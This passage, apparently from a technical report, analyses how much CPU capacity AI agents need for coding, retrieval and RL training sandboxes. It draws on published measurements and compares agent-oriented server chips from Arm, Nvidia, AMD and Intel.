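Choi and colleagues found the largest effect of extra cores, the 13-fold improvement that the Brown University researchers cite, in one of three kinds of task. The agents received one request every two seconds. The last column shows how much faster they finished with eight cores than with two.

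| Task | Share of time in local tools | Average CPU use, in cores | Speed-up from 2 to 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | 62% | 0.86 | 13.0 times |
| Web search | 10.5% | 0.14 | 1.04 times |
| Coding | 39% | 0.22 | 1.88 times |

With two cores, document searches queued up and slowed each other down, so most of the delay was waiting. Most of that waiting disappeared with eight cores, which is why the speedup was 13-fold with only four times as many cores. Two cores were far too few for this load, and going from eight to 32 would not necessarily bring a similar gain.

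Choi and colleagues also reduced part of the delay without adding cores. When they let only as many searches run at once as there were cores, the document agent became 3.2 times as fast on average. The same limit made coding agents 2.8 times slower, because commands that the CPU could have handled together had to wait their turn. In another test, the three kinds of agent shared six cores. Moving one core from web search to document questions and limiting simultaneous searches cut the average time by 32%.

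The limit was sometimes the disk rather than the CPU cores. In one of the coding tests, the disk was already writing at nearly its maximum speed under the lightest load, so buying more CPUs would not have helped that agent.

### More cores or faster cores for coding agents

In the Brown University experiment of November 2026, Adiletta and colleagues studied how coding agents use a CPU, with 39 tasks from a test set called Terminal-Bench. They found that extra cores barely helped a single agent. They also varied the clock speed, which sets how quickly a core works through its instructions. Raising it from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, an increase of 120%, made the median task 1.15 times as fast for one agent and 1.34 times as fast for eight agents on eight cores.

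That is a small improvement for more than doubling the clock speed, and the average times suggest why. Outside the model, a task took 28.0 seconds at 2.5 gigahertz, 24.1 at 4.5 and 23.2 at 5.5. These figures almost exactly fit a fixed time of about 19 seconds plus a part inversely proportional to clock speed, which falls from about nine seconds to four. Slow memory does not explain the 19 seconds, since doubling the memory's data rate changed the median by about 1%. Much of that time was probably spent waiting, for example for a disk or a download. In one coding session that Chang and colleagues traced, the slowest command installed a software package and took 171 times as long as the quickest.

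If this reading is right, the average task needed about five core-seconds at 4.5 gigahertz rather than 25. A single core could then serve several agents in turn, since each would leave it idle most of the time. This is a rough inference from three averages, and the researchers do not draw it themselves. They suspect the CPU's caches account for some of the delay, but say they need more detailed measurements to find out.

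Sharing a chip still slows agents down. With eight agents on eight cores, the median task took 13.4 seconds, compared with 11.1 for an agent running alone. Going by the median, the eight cores did the work of about six and a half. Chang and colleagues measured a similar loss on a server. They ran the same software installation task in eight Codex sandboxes, first with 16 CPUs reserved for each sandbox and then with all 128 CPUs shared among them. The average time rose from 54 to 66 seconds, a factor of 1.22.

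An operator could avoid that delay by reserving cores for each agent, but those cores would sit idle whenever the agent waited for the model. For most uses, a 22% delay in the tools seems preferable to reserving cores. The experiment does not show how much the delay grows with a smaller pool or more agents.

Terminal-Bench also contains tasks that can use many cores. Chang and colleagues picked ten that run compute-heavy code and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. The extra cores shortened the tool work until the model took most of the time. The Brown result describes the typical task in a set where a few long jobs raise the average, and it comes from one desktop processor and one 30-billion-parameter model. Server processors with many cores usually run at lower clock speeds than this desktop chip, so it is still disputed whether buyers should prefer more cores or faster ones.

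### Splitting text into tokens

Tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, is a much smaller job than running a test suite, but agents repeat it at every step. Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues (2026), in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving*, timed it on a server with one Nvidia H100 GPU. When the GPU had to process all of a long prompt, tokenization took 1 or 2% of the time before the first token of the answer. When the GPU could reuse cached results for most of the prompt, the share rose to 49% for a model with 32 billion parameters and 67% for one with 8 billion. The smaller model's prompt was also longer, at 130,000 tokens compared with 40,500. *TokTier* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 10% to 64%, as the cached share of the prompt approaches 99%.

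Caching removes most of the GPU's work, but the CPU takes about as long with or without it. The percentages, however, cover only the wait for the first token. Siavashi and colleagues cite a record of about 4,300 coding sessions in which a typical call to the model reused 119,000 cached tokens and produced 214 new ones. Splitting a prompt of about that length into tokens took 235 milliseconds with the standard software in Nvidia's Dynamo serving system. If the model then wrote one token every 13 milliseconds, the speed in the earlier *Blink* test, the answer would take 2.8 seconds to write. Tokenization would account for less than a tenth of the call.

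Better software can reduce the number of CPUs needed. The researchers calculated how many GPUs a single Dynamo frontend, the program that receives requests for a group of GPUs, could keep supplied with prompts of 121,000 tokens. It could supply two GPUs with the standard tokenizer, 32 with gigatoken, a faster tokenizer that also runs on the CPU, and 56 with the researchers' own tokenizer, which runs on a GPU. These counts assume that each GPU receives 9.25 requests a second, a rate taken from the busiest hour of a public usage record. A company that bought frontend CPUs based on the standard tokenizer would buy 16 times as many as it would need with gigatoken.

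### Tools that run better on a GPU

Other research found that many agent tools run faster on GPUs than on CPUs. In *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads*, Lu and Reda (2026), also at Brown University, timed 19 tools on an Nvidia RTX A5500 GPU and an AMD server CPU. Eleven ran more than five times as fast on the GPU. For four others, the GPU's advantage was smaller or depended on circumstances, and three had no GPU version. Only one, a program that merges document data, was clearly better on the CPU, because moving its data to the GPU took far longer than the calculation.

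This result depends largely on the choice of tools, as it did in the Georgia Tech and Intel study, but here the choice skews the result in the opposite direction. The 11 tools that favoured the GPU are AI models for jobs such as recognizing speech, reading handwriting and classifying text. Two are small versions of the language model Llama. The list has no compiler or test suite, though these take up much of a coding agent's tool time. The three tools without a GPU version (a web search, a program that reads PDF files and one that analyses logs) look much more like what agents do between calls to the model.

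Lu and Reda's search measurements cast more doubt on the 90.6% figure. Searching a collection small enough to fit in the GPU's memory took 18 milliseconds on the GPU and 43 on the CPU. The Georgia Tech and Intel test thus ran retrieval on the CPU mainly because of the size of its collection.

Even so, spare CPU capacity can be useful for tools that run faster on a GPU. A GPU has to load a model before running it, and with loading time included, only three of the 16 tools with a GPU version were faster on the GPU for a single use. GPUs can also become crowded. Four tools running together on the GPU took 988 milliseconds to finish. When Lu and Reda moved the search to the CPU, the search slowed from 397 to 706 milliseconds, but the whole job finished in 812 milliseconds.

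### From a share of time to a number of CPUs

A buyer can use the share of an agent's time that tools take to estimate how much faster tools could help users. Eliminating tool time would make an agent 1.6 times as fast if tools take 38% of its time, and 2.9 times as fast if they take 65%. A company whose customers pay for quick answers could reasonably spend more on CPUs in the second case.

A buyer cannot work out how many CPUs to install from the share of time spent on tools alone. Web search was among the slowest tasks that Choi and colleagues tested, but used the least CPU time because the agent was mostly waiting for websites. Even in coding, where local tools took 39% of the time, CPU use averaged only 0.22 cores overall and little more than half a core while the tools were running.

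Waiting also accounts for much of the CPU's share of the time in figures Intel has published. In *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, an article for Intel, Eibschitz Segal cites an analysis of 739 conversations with the coding agent Claude Code. CPU processing and waiting took less than 1% of the total time for a single request and as much as 15% with 32 requests at once. Most of the increase came from scheduling and queues. She argues that CPU delays leave expensive GPUs idle, but this is true only when the GPU has no other requests to serve.

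Estimating how many cores each accelerator needs requires knowing the CPU work and the accelerator work in each task. The tests by Choi and colleagues measured only the CPU work, because Gemini runs on Google's computers, but the *Blink* test can be used to estimate the accelerator work roughly. The longest coding tasks took about 95 seconds and called the model 37 times. They used 0.22 cores on average, which comes to about 21 core-seconds. If each call used 0.14 accelerator-seconds, as in the *Blink* test of a small model, the calls would take about five accelerator-seconds in total. Each busy accelerator would then need about four busy cores.

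Answering questions about documents takes far more CPU time. Eight cores were roughly enough for one request every two seconds, so each request used at most about 16 core-seconds. Each request called the model only three times. Under the same assumption about accelerator time, each busy accelerator could need as many as 38 busy cores.

One 136-core AGI CPU for every two accelerators would provide 68 cores per accelerator. That would be plenty for the coding agents even if the cores were busy only a tenth of the time, but it might be enough for the document agents only if the cores were busy more than half the time. A larger model would reduce the number of cores needed per accelerator because each call would take more accelerator time, while a faster accelerator would increase it.

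## CPU use observed in running agent systems

Laboratory tests suggest that a busy accelerator serving coding agents needs only a few busy CPU cores. Operators have to buy more than that because cores also sit idle, and how many more depends on how agents behave when hundreds of them share the same machines. The companies that run agents at that scale publish little about it, so the public evidence consists of a few records from cloud platforms, some with the absolute numbers removed, and smaller experiments that imitate those platforms.

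### Long idle periods and short bursts

The largest public record comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a June 2026 sample of 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls. Agents ran almost one tool per model call, or nearly 60 per session on average, so heavy tool use is routine outside the laboratory. The number of tool calls does not measure data center CPU demand, because a call can be a file read that takes milliseconds or a long test suite, and it may run on the programmer's own computer.

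Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, examined an eight-hour record of CPU and memory use from one working day on a commercial platform of the Chinese company Ant Group. Readings were taken every minute in about 100 sandboxes, each containing a harness similar to OpenClaw and its tools. CPU use was low with sharp spikes. The researchers rescaled the published values to protect the company's data, so readers can't work out from them how many cores an agent used. Readings a minute apart also miss much of what happens in a burst of a second or two.

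The researchers therefore repeated the measurement in their own laboratory using Aries, a recording system they had built, which took a reading every second. The CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time and the memory more than 50%. While tools were running, the idle share fell below 20% for both. The 80% figure comes from controlled experiments on public test tasks, and the Ant Group record supports only the general pattern. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the finding of idle CPUs, because the study included employees of AMD, which sells server CPUs, and Amazon, which rents them out.

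A separate study by researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin found the same pattern, according to Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026), published in August. The study, which *Ready Cohorts* (2026) lists as *Architectural implications of agentic AI workflows* by Yang, Liu, Zhang and Stojkovic, draws on Azure records and experiments with open-source agents. CPU use stayed low for long periods and rose sharply when tools ran. In one experiment, a single job set off 580 model calls and 552 tool calls. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told Network World that tools took at least as long as the model in more than 27% of requests.

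Tools can load the CPU heavily even when its average use is low. *AgentLens* (2026) compared ten software frameworks for building agents, and in nine of them most tool calls used the CPU intensively once they had started. The average is low because the agent then waits for the model, and its sandbox usually keeps its resources during the wait. According to *TenonAgent* (2026), common management software such as Kubernetes gives each sandbox fixed limits that last for the agent's whole job.

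### Memory can run out before cores do

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a core a coding agent uses. The researchers ran Claude Code on software repair tasks, 33 times with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 times with GLM-4.7-Flash, all on one 24-core desktop machine. The test used public tasks rather than a commercial service, but each agent ran in its own container, as it would in the cloud. CPU use averaged 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, and peaked above 1.75 cores.

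Memory use varied even more. The harness needed about 185 megabytes throughout, while tests and software installations raised the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, and sometimes to 4 gigabytes, in bursts of one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, which involved a medical imaging library, peak memory was 15.4 times the average. That ratio describes memory in a single task, so it can't be used to estimate how many spare cores an agent needs.

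If every agent reserves its peak of 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory, 128 gigabytes is enough for 32 to 64 agents. Even 64 agents would use less than 36% of the machine's CPU capacity. By the same figures, filling all 136 cores of an AGI CPU would take about 1,000 agents, and they would reserve 2 to 4 terabytes of memory.

A company that runs out of memory may buy another server and get another CPU with it, so agents could raise CPU sales even while most cores were idle. But a buyer who knew that memory was the limit would choose servers with more memory per core. Agents can also share memory, though this is riskier than sharing cores. A shortage of cores slows down everyone's tools, but when memory runs short the operating system may kill a process, and the agent can lose its work.

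Shi, Shen and Ding (2026) ran ten coding agents at once for an experiment on the environmental effects of AI, reported in *Beyond Energy*. Each agent ran in a container with 1.5 logical cores and 12 gigabytes of memory, an allocation based on the use they had observed. (Many processors present each physical core to software as two logical ones.) Together, the containers took up nearly all of a rented machine with 16 logical cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The CPU allocation is 11 to 20 times the average CPU use in the *AgentCgroup* tests. Some of that gap probably comes from their older, slower processor, but most of it is room for bursts.

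### Cores per accelerator for a coding agent

Average CPU use is more useful alongside a measurement of how many agents one accelerator can serve, which *KAIROS* provides. In its test, a single Nvidia H100 ran a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and a new software repair task arrived every 12.5 seconds on average. The GPU kept up with the tasks, with about 17 agents active at any time. Each task therefore took at most 12.5 accelerator-seconds on average.

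CPU time per task can be estimated from the *AgentCgroup* tests, which used similar tasks. With Haiku, a task took 5.8 minutes on average and used 13.2% of a core, or about 46 core-seconds. With GLM, a task took longer but used less of a core, for a total of about 49 core-seconds. Dividing these totals by 12.5 H100-seconds per task gives roughly four busy cores for each busy H100. This estimate combines different agents and models, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it matches the figure of about four for coding agents that follows from the measurements by Choi and colleagues.

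How many cores the operator then provides is largely a matter of policy:

| How the operator provides cores | Cores for 17 agents on one H100 |
|---|---|
| Only the average CPU work | 4 |
| A shared pool that is busy half the time | 8 |
| One core for each agent | 17 |
| 1.5 logical cores for each agent | 26 |

One AGI CPU for every two accelerators would provide 68 cores per accelerator, more than enough in every row. But newer accelerators are faster than the H100. One that could serve five times as many of these agents would need 20 cores for the average work, 40 in a shared pool that was half busy, and almost 130 if 1.5 cores were reserved for each agent. The 68 cores would still be enough for a company that shared them among agents, but a company that reserved cores for each agent would have to buy more CPUs. With larger models, each accelerator would need fewer cores in all of these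 cases.

### Clusters whose totals mislead

Tencent's cluster appears to have far more CPUs than the preceding evidence implies. In *SwarmX*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested software there that decides which machine should handle each request. The paper gives the size of the production system as nearly 1,000 GPUs and one million CPU cores in one passage, and as several million cores in another. Its detailed description lists 880 GPUs, so even one million cores would be more than 1,100 per GPU.

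Dividing the million CPU cores by the 880 GPUs does not give a ratio for agents, or even for AI, because they run separate services at the same company. The million cores convert video from one format to another, a service that uses no GPUs and that Huang and colleagues describe as not AI-native. Another service reads text in videos on tens of thousands of CPU cores. The 880 GPUs run a third service, which analyses the content of Tencent's traffic. Huang and colleagues used a different set of 128 GPUs for their detailed tests of OpenClaw and a coding agent.

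The researchers' account of running the system supports Haas better. Teams at Tencent valued the new software partly because it stopped them from adding GPUs when CPU work was the bottleneck. Some operators therefore do run short of CPU capacity and mistake it for a GPU shortage, although the researchers give no figure for how often this happens.

At Harvard, by contrast, people who ran coding agents used about 45% fewer CPU core-hours (one core for one hour) per GPU-hour than other users did. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) covers a research cluster with more than 122,000 CPU cores and 2,000 GPUs from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Agent users made up 19.5% of observed users and submitted 55.8% of the jobs. They accounted for 29.1% of core-hours but 42.7% of GPU-hours. If these shares apply to the cluster's overall totals, agent users used about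 34 core-hours per GPU-hour and everyone else used about 61.

The comparison does not refute Haas. Commercial agents such as Claude Code normally call models in an AI company's data center, so Harvard's GPUs were mostly doing scientific work submitted by agents and their users. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues also caution that the two groups of users differ. Machine learning researchers may be more likely to use agents, and they would need GPUs anyway. The cluster does show that an agent with access to GPUs will send them work, so heavier tool use does not necessarily favour CPUs.

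The evidence better supports Haas's description of how agents behave. The agents at Harvard issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, about 21 times the human rate, and kept working through nights and weekends. A third of their jobs ended within a minute, compared with 9% of jobs that people submitted. But all users together used only about half of the core-hours available on the cluster in those weeks, so the agents had not exhausted its CPUs, though individual queues may still have been long.

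### Sandboxes for training agents

AI companies also run agents to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this procedure alternates between rollouts, in which the model works through its tasks, and updates to the weights. In a common method, several attempts start from the same point so that the software can compare their scores. A coding agent needs a separate sandbox for each attempt because each attempt changes files and runs programs.

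If all attempts at a task get the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so many companies launch extra attempts. In one training run, the total number of attempts reached 5.7 times the size the user had set. A large run can therefore need thousands of sandboxes at once, which is probably the strongest argument for big racks of CPUs without accelerators.

Public measurements of the CPU work in such runs are scarce. Gao and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, timed training on 16 GPUs and found that rollouts took more than 70% of the time. Their agents were learning a simple grid game and household tasks described in text, which involve far less CPU work than compiling software. According to *Zetta ζ* (2026), some simulators for training robots compute each robot's movements on CPUs, while others run many simulated robots together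 on a GPU.

If coding sandboxes in training behave like those in the *AgentCgroup* tests, 2,000 of them would keep roughly 150 to 260 cores busy on average, which two AGI CPUs could provide. At 1.5 cores each, the same sandboxes would take up 3,000 cores, or 23 chips.

Operators have good reasons to stay closer to the higher figure during training. Attempts that start together also set up their containers together, and Zheng, Yang and colleagues found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of a task's total time. *TideSand* (2026) also warns that when sandboxes compete for resources, tools run more slowly and the agent's final score changes. A correct program that missed a time limit because its CPU was busy would count as a failure, and the model would learn from that incorrect result.

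CPU demand falls after the start of each round. In tests by Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30% of the rollout, and a few slow ones took up the rest of the time. A company that buys enough CPUs for the start of each round will leave many of them idle later, unless it starts new attempts as old ones finish or gives the cores other work.

### Sharing idle cores

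Haas was describing a way to use a chip when he told Thompson that each core could run its own agent. The observations from running systems are a serious objection to forecasting from this that a million agents will need a million cores. If an agent's CPU is idle four fifths of the time, several agents can share it.

Sharing CPU cores saves more per agent as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent needs one full core for 20% of the time, at moments unrelated to what other agents are doing. Ten agents need two cores on average, but six to meet demand 99.9% of the time. A thousand agents need 200 on average, and about 240 to meet demand equally often. The requirement falls from 0.6 cores per agent to 0.24 because bursts even out in a large group. Two AGI CPUs could then serve the thousand agents, whereas giving each agent its own core would take eight.

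The assumption that bursts are unrelated is the weak point. *TideSand* notes that several agents may finish with the model at the same time and start demanding tools together, so a machine can run short of cores even when its average use is moderate. Cloud operators already deal with similar peaks from websites, which also tend to be busy at the same hours. Individual agents are harder to plan for than websites because the same task can run differently each time. When Zheng, Yang and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent solved it differently each time and took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. This variation should also keep agents that start together from continuing to demand tools at the same time.

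Operators can instead lend idle cores to other jobs and take them back when tools need them. The Azure and Texas researchers designed a server architecture called Agora to do this, and it raised CPU use by about 30%. When the agents were not very active, a second job on the same server ran at about 95% of the speed it would reach alone. Agora also cut the delays of the slowest agent requests by a factor of 2.5, according to Network World. The benefit is largest for a company like Microsoft, which always has other work waiting for CPUs. A startup that runs only agents may have no other work for its spare cores.

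An operator can also suspend a sandbox between tool calls by saving its state, shutting it down and restoring it before the next call. Park and colleagues estimated the cost by applying Amazon's prices to recorded tool calls. Suspending the sandbox after every call would have cut the charge for CPU and memory by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring would have raised the total bill to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it running. If snapshots were free and instant, the bill would be about a third of that cost. These estimates depend on Amazon's prices, which could change quickly.

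Snapshot overhead is a weak argument for CPU demand, because an operating system can give an idle sandbox's core to another program within a fraction of a second without taking a snapshot. Suspending a sandbox mainly frees its memory, so high snapshot overhead is a reason to buy more memory. It is a reason to buy more cores only if the operator has reserved a fixed set of them for each agent.

### What slow tools cost the accelerator

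A better argument for spare cores is that they are cheap compared with the accelerators they serve. If an accelerator cost as much as 200 cores, for example, adding 20 cores per accelerator would raise the combined cost by less than 10%. The extra cores would pay for themselves if they let the accelerators complete 10% more work, even if the cores sat idle most of the day.

GPU memory largely determines how many agents a GPU can serve at once, because waiting agents' conversations take up memory while their tools run. Park and colleagues calculated from the Ant Group record that 25 gigabytes of GPU memory could hold more than 176 ordinary requests but only 40 from agents. In their own test with 32 active agents on one H100, the GPU typically processed 22 requests at once because its memory was nearly full, and some of the others had to wait.

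An operator can free the memory by deleting a waiting agent's cached results, but the accelerator must then recalculate them when the tool finishes. *SAGA* (2026) found that coding agents on a 32-GPU cluster spent 38% of their total time waiting for the system to rebuild results it had discarded during tool calls. Faster tools would leave less time for the system to discard results, so a slow CPU can waste accelerator time even when there are plenty of other requests to serve.

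This is a good reason not to run CPUs at their limit, but it does not show how many cores are worth buying. Better rules for keeping cached results, or cheaper memory to store them in, could recover much of the same time.

### Accelerators sit idle too

The earlier formula shows that idle CPUs raise the number of cores per accelerator only if the accelerators are busier than the CPUs, which they may not be. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of requests from a production service on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs running a small model, and the GPUs used an average of only 18.9% of their computing capacity and 14.3% of their memory. Operators build for the busiest moments. In a Microsoft record the researchers also examined, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the day's average number of requests, and one second had more than four times the average for the surrounding five minutes.

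If accelerators are 19% busy and CPUs just under 20%, the two figures nearly cancel out, and the operator needs about as many cores per accelerator as the work itself requires, or roughly four for the coding agents on an H100. The comparison is loose, because the requests did not come from agents and using 19% of a GPU's capacity is not quite the same as being busy 19% of the time. Still, an estimate that counts the idle time of CPUs but not of accelerators would overstate the number of cores needed.

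Better use of accelerators would raise the ratio of CPU cores to GPUs. ROSE, a system by Gao and colleagues, uses the quiet periods of serving GPUs to run training rollouts, which need environments to run in. Agora, the Azure and Texas design, freed about a third of the GPUs by packing more agents onto each one. That would leave about 50% more CPU cores for each remaining GPU, even if the operator bought no CPUs.

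Power also limits how many spare cores a data center can keep. *KAIROS* notes in its background section that GPUs use most of the power in agent systems. Idle cores use less power than busy ones, but in a building with a fixed power supply, a large reserve of them still takes electricity that could run more accelerators. This trade-off underlies Haas's estimate of CPU cores per gigawatt.

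## What chipmakers' designs assume about agent work

The number of CPUs a company needs for a given amount of agent work depends on which chip it buys. To give 100,000 agents a core each, it would need 1,137 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs, 736 of Arm's AGI CPUs, 391 of AMD's largest Venice chips or 348 of Intel's Clearwater Forest chips. All four companies advertise these processors for agents, but they have made very different guesses about what agents need. The table also counts threads, because some cores can run two programs at once.

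| Chip | Cores | Threads | What the design favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 136 | Low power per core, ordinary memory |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 176 | Fast cores, fast memory, a direct link to Nvidia's GPUs |
| AMD Venice (largest version) | 256 | 512 | Many jobs at once on large cores |
| Intel Clearwater Forest (largest version) | 288 | 288 | Many small, low-power cores |

### Arm's choice of power and memory

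Arm rates the AGI CPU at 300 watts, which comes to 2.2 watts per core. The Next Platform gives 3.9 watts for a core of Intel's large Xeon 6980P, but only 2.3 for one of Sierra Forest, an earlier Intel chip with small cores. Low power per core is therefore nothing new, though The Next Platform expects Arm's cores to be a lot faster than Sierra Forest's. (A product brief at the launch put the chip's power at up to 420 watts, which Mohamed Awad said could be a typo. Arm gave 300 watts again at the Hot Chips conference in August.)

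The AGI CPU has no boost mode, a feature that lets a chip run faster for a short time. Awad argued that higher clock speeds use more power and that chips cannot sustain a boost for long, according to Briefly's *Arm says AI agents need a new CPU. Intel doesn't buy it*. His argument is stronger for a chip that hundreds of agents share, because their bursts of work even out. A single agent would seem ideal for boosting, since it works in short bursts between long idle periods.

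Arm gave each core about 6 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory. Awad called 4 to 6 gigabytes per second the "sweet spot" for an agent's process. Reaching 6 requires DDR5-8800 memory, which was not yet on the market in August. With slower DDR5-6400, each core would get about 4.5 gigabytes per second, still within Awad's range. Awad cited no measurements, and in the Brown University tests, a faster memory data rate barely helped a single coding agent. Searching large document collections probably needs the bandwidth more than a coding agent does.

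Memory capacity may matter more than bandwidth. Haas told Thompson that Arm chose standard memory over the low-power kind used in Vera because it was somewhat cheaper and allowed more capacity. An AGI CPU can take up to 6 terabytes, enough for the roughly 1,000 coding agents that would fill its cores. That capacity fits the evidence better than Haas's picture of one agent per core, although a company must be able to afford the memory. Haas also said that memory was the most likely limit on Arm's chip sales.

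### Feeding GPUs or saving power

Thompson asked Haas whether, in a data center full of expensive GPUs, a CPU's ability to keep them supplied matters more than its efficiency. Haas said "yes to both". When Thompson told him to pick one, Haas praised Vera as a chip designed to feed Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, with a very fast link and the right number of cores. He saw a different place for his own chip, in air-cooled racks away from the liquid-cooled GPU racks. He said data centers have room for these racks and operators now want to fill that space with CPUs.

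Vera's memory can deliver up to 1.2 terabytes per second, according to IT-Online, or nearly 14 gigabytes per second for each core, more than twice the AGI CPU's per-core figure. In *There's no such thing as an agentic CPU*, Mann (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that agents will have "very little patience" with CPUs because the GPUs beside them cost so much. Mann, an editor at the technology publication The Register, notes that Huang has a commercial interest in saying this, since he sells the GPUs.

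Thompson's point seems right for a head node, where a few extra watts per core are a small drawback if they keep an accelerator from sitting idle. A direct link to the GPU is much less useful in a separate rack that runs tools, because the agent mostly exchanges text with the model over an ordinary network. Efficiency matters more there, particularly if the operator wants to add four times as many cores without taking power from accelerators, as Haas assumes.

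Nvidia also sells Vera in a separate liquid-cooled rack of 256 CPUs, with 22,528 cores. Awad described a liquid-cooled rack of Arm's AGI CPUs with about 45,000 cores, and Intel showed a 100-kilowatt design with 36,864. The largest of these racks has about twice as many cores as the smallest, but they may differ much less in the work they can do.

### Core count against core speed

Haas told Thompson that the number of cores would be "quite important" and that efficiency would probably matter as much as the speed of each core. AMD argued similarly in June that the number of agents a rack can run at once matters more than how quickly it responds to each. Nvidia, by contrast, built Vera for quick responses.

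Arm has since given a more qualified answer. Ravi Malhotra, who directs solutions architecture for its cloud AI business, said in October that no two agents are the same. *智能体AI重写CPU考卷* (陶, 2026) reports his examples. Compiling and testing code takes a long time, so the speed of each agent's core matters a great deal. Personal assistants mostly make short requests to websites and databases, so total throughput matters more.

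Malhotra also said that one or two coding agents per core might be enough, and that more could break an operator's promises about response time. The low average CPU use in the Claude Code tests would allow far more agents to share a core. Both can be true, since average use is a poor guide to the slowest requests, but an operator who follows Malhotra's advice will buy several times as many cores as the average work requires.

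Faster cores help little when an agent is waiting for something else, as the Brown clock-speed results suggest, but they help more with compiling. Nvidia reports that Vera compiled the Linux kernel in 20 seconds in tests by the hardware site Phoronix. Per core, that was twice as fast as a 128-core x86 chip. Comparing chips by core count alone would therefore badly underestimate the 88-core Vera on this job.

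### Two threads on one core

Simultaneous multithreading, or SMT, lets one core work on two threads, or sequences of instructions. When one thread waits for data from memory, the core can carry on with the other. Both threads share the core's arithmetic units and caches, so each usually runs more slowly than it would alone, but together they often get more done. Vera and Venice have SMT, while the AGI CPU and Clearwater Forest do not.

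At the launch, Awad told reporters that SMT suits programs that need little bandwidth and spend much of their time waiting. With agents, he said, expensive accelerators may be waiting for the CPU, so "the last thing you want to do" is split a core's memory and network bandwidth between two jobs. He showed a chart in which SMT reduced each thread's performance on an x86 chip and added little to the number of threads a rack could sustain. The Next Platform notes that Arm did not name the chip or the workload.

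SMT fills short gaps in a core's work, such as the roughly 100 nanoseconds that it waits for memory. Agents' idle periods are much longer, and the operating system can already fill them by giving a waiting agent's core to another program, so they add little to the case for SMT. The feature is useful to an agent operator mainly when many tools are running at once and total output matters more than the speed of each.

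Bandwidth is a weaker argument against Venice than against older x86 chips. With the fastest memory in AMD's (2026) white paper, Venice's 16 channels would supply about 1.6 terabytes per second. That is 6.4 gigabytes per second for each core, or 3.2 for each of 512 threads, which is below Awad's range. A buyer who agrees with Awad could turn SMT off and have slightly more bandwidth per core than on the AGI CPU. Arm can still object to the power and chip area SMT uses. The Next Platform adds that SMT gives attackers another method of attack, which is a concern for operators whose sandboxes run unreviewed code.

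Whether a chip has SMT does not depend on whether it uses Arm or x86, although Awad's remarks about "legacy" x86 features might suggest otherwise. Vera uses Arm's instruction set and has SMT, while Intel has left it out of its small-core chips. Diamond Rapids, a 256-core Intel processor due in 2027, will have half as many threads as Venice, or one per core, according to TechRadar's *Diamonds, Crescents and Wildcats* (2026). At the launch, Mann asked Awad why, if SMT is bad for agents, customers shouldn't buy Intel's small-core chips. Awad replied that Intel had concentrated on fitting in as many cores as possible, and told him to look at the memory bandwidth.

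### Whether agents need a special CPU

Kevork Kechichian, who runs Intel's data center group and was once a vice president at Arm, questioned whether customers want specialized CPUs for agents, according to Noqta. Wccftech's *Intel Isn’t Impressed By ARM’s AGI CPU*, citing his interview with The Register, reports that he saw nothing new in Arm's chip. Kechichian has x86 chips to sell, and a new category of CPU would mostly benefit his competitors.

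The history of the AGI CPU supports him, though. The Next Platform described its core design and the larger subsystem around it in February 2024, well before the current enthusiasm for agents. Haas told Thompson that such a subsystem contains probably 95% of the technology on a finished chip. The rest is mainly the connections to memory and other devices, so Arm could most easily have fitted those parts to agents. Amazon's 192-core Graviton 5 uses the same cores.

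Mike Clark, AMD's chief architect for the Zen family of cores, and Madhu Rangarajan, an AMD vice president, said in November that the company had not foreseen agents when it began work on Venice. In Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP and chief Zen architect rebuke claims*, AMD still calls Venice the best CPU for agent work. Mann, who is not selling a chip, reaches much the same conclusion as Kechichian. He argues that agents run ordinary applications, some of which need bandwidth while others need large caches or high clock speeds.

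Haas could still be right about the number of CPUs. If agents run ordinary software, they could need a great many ordinary CPUs, and Intel promotes its Xeons for that purpose. But companies could then also run agents on servers they already own. A buyer with thousands of half-idle x86 cores has no technical reason to order a rack of AGI CPUs instead of using those cores, unless power or space is short.

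### More cores per chip

Haas told Thompson that he could "absolutely" see chips with 256 cores and "possibly" 512. AMD has already reached 256, and Intel has passed it. A 512-core chip would greatly reduce the number of chips needed to run agents. A company that wants 100,000 cores today needs 736 AGI CPUs. If it later wants 400,000 cores and can buy 512-core chips, it will need 782 of them, only 6% more chips for four times as many cores.

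Memory bandwidth may rule out a 512-core chip for now. At 6 gigabytes per second per core, it would need about 3 terabytes per second, nearly four times what the AGI CPU has and almost twice what Venice can reach. Haas said the limit would be supplying the cores with data. Designers could accept less bandwidth per core, but Arm would then have to give up its main argument against Intel's small-core chips.

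Selling fewer chips would not necessarily reduce Arm's revenue, because a 512-core processor would take more silicon than a 136-core one and would presumably cost more. Arm could therefore grow even if it sold hardly any more chips. Head nodes differ because the server's design fixes their number, and larger chips only leave them with more spare capacity.

### Performance claims and independent tests

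When it launched the AGI CPU, Arm estimated that the chip would deliver more than twice the performance per rack of x86 chips and save up to $10 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Arm launches 136-core AGI CPU for data centers* (2026).

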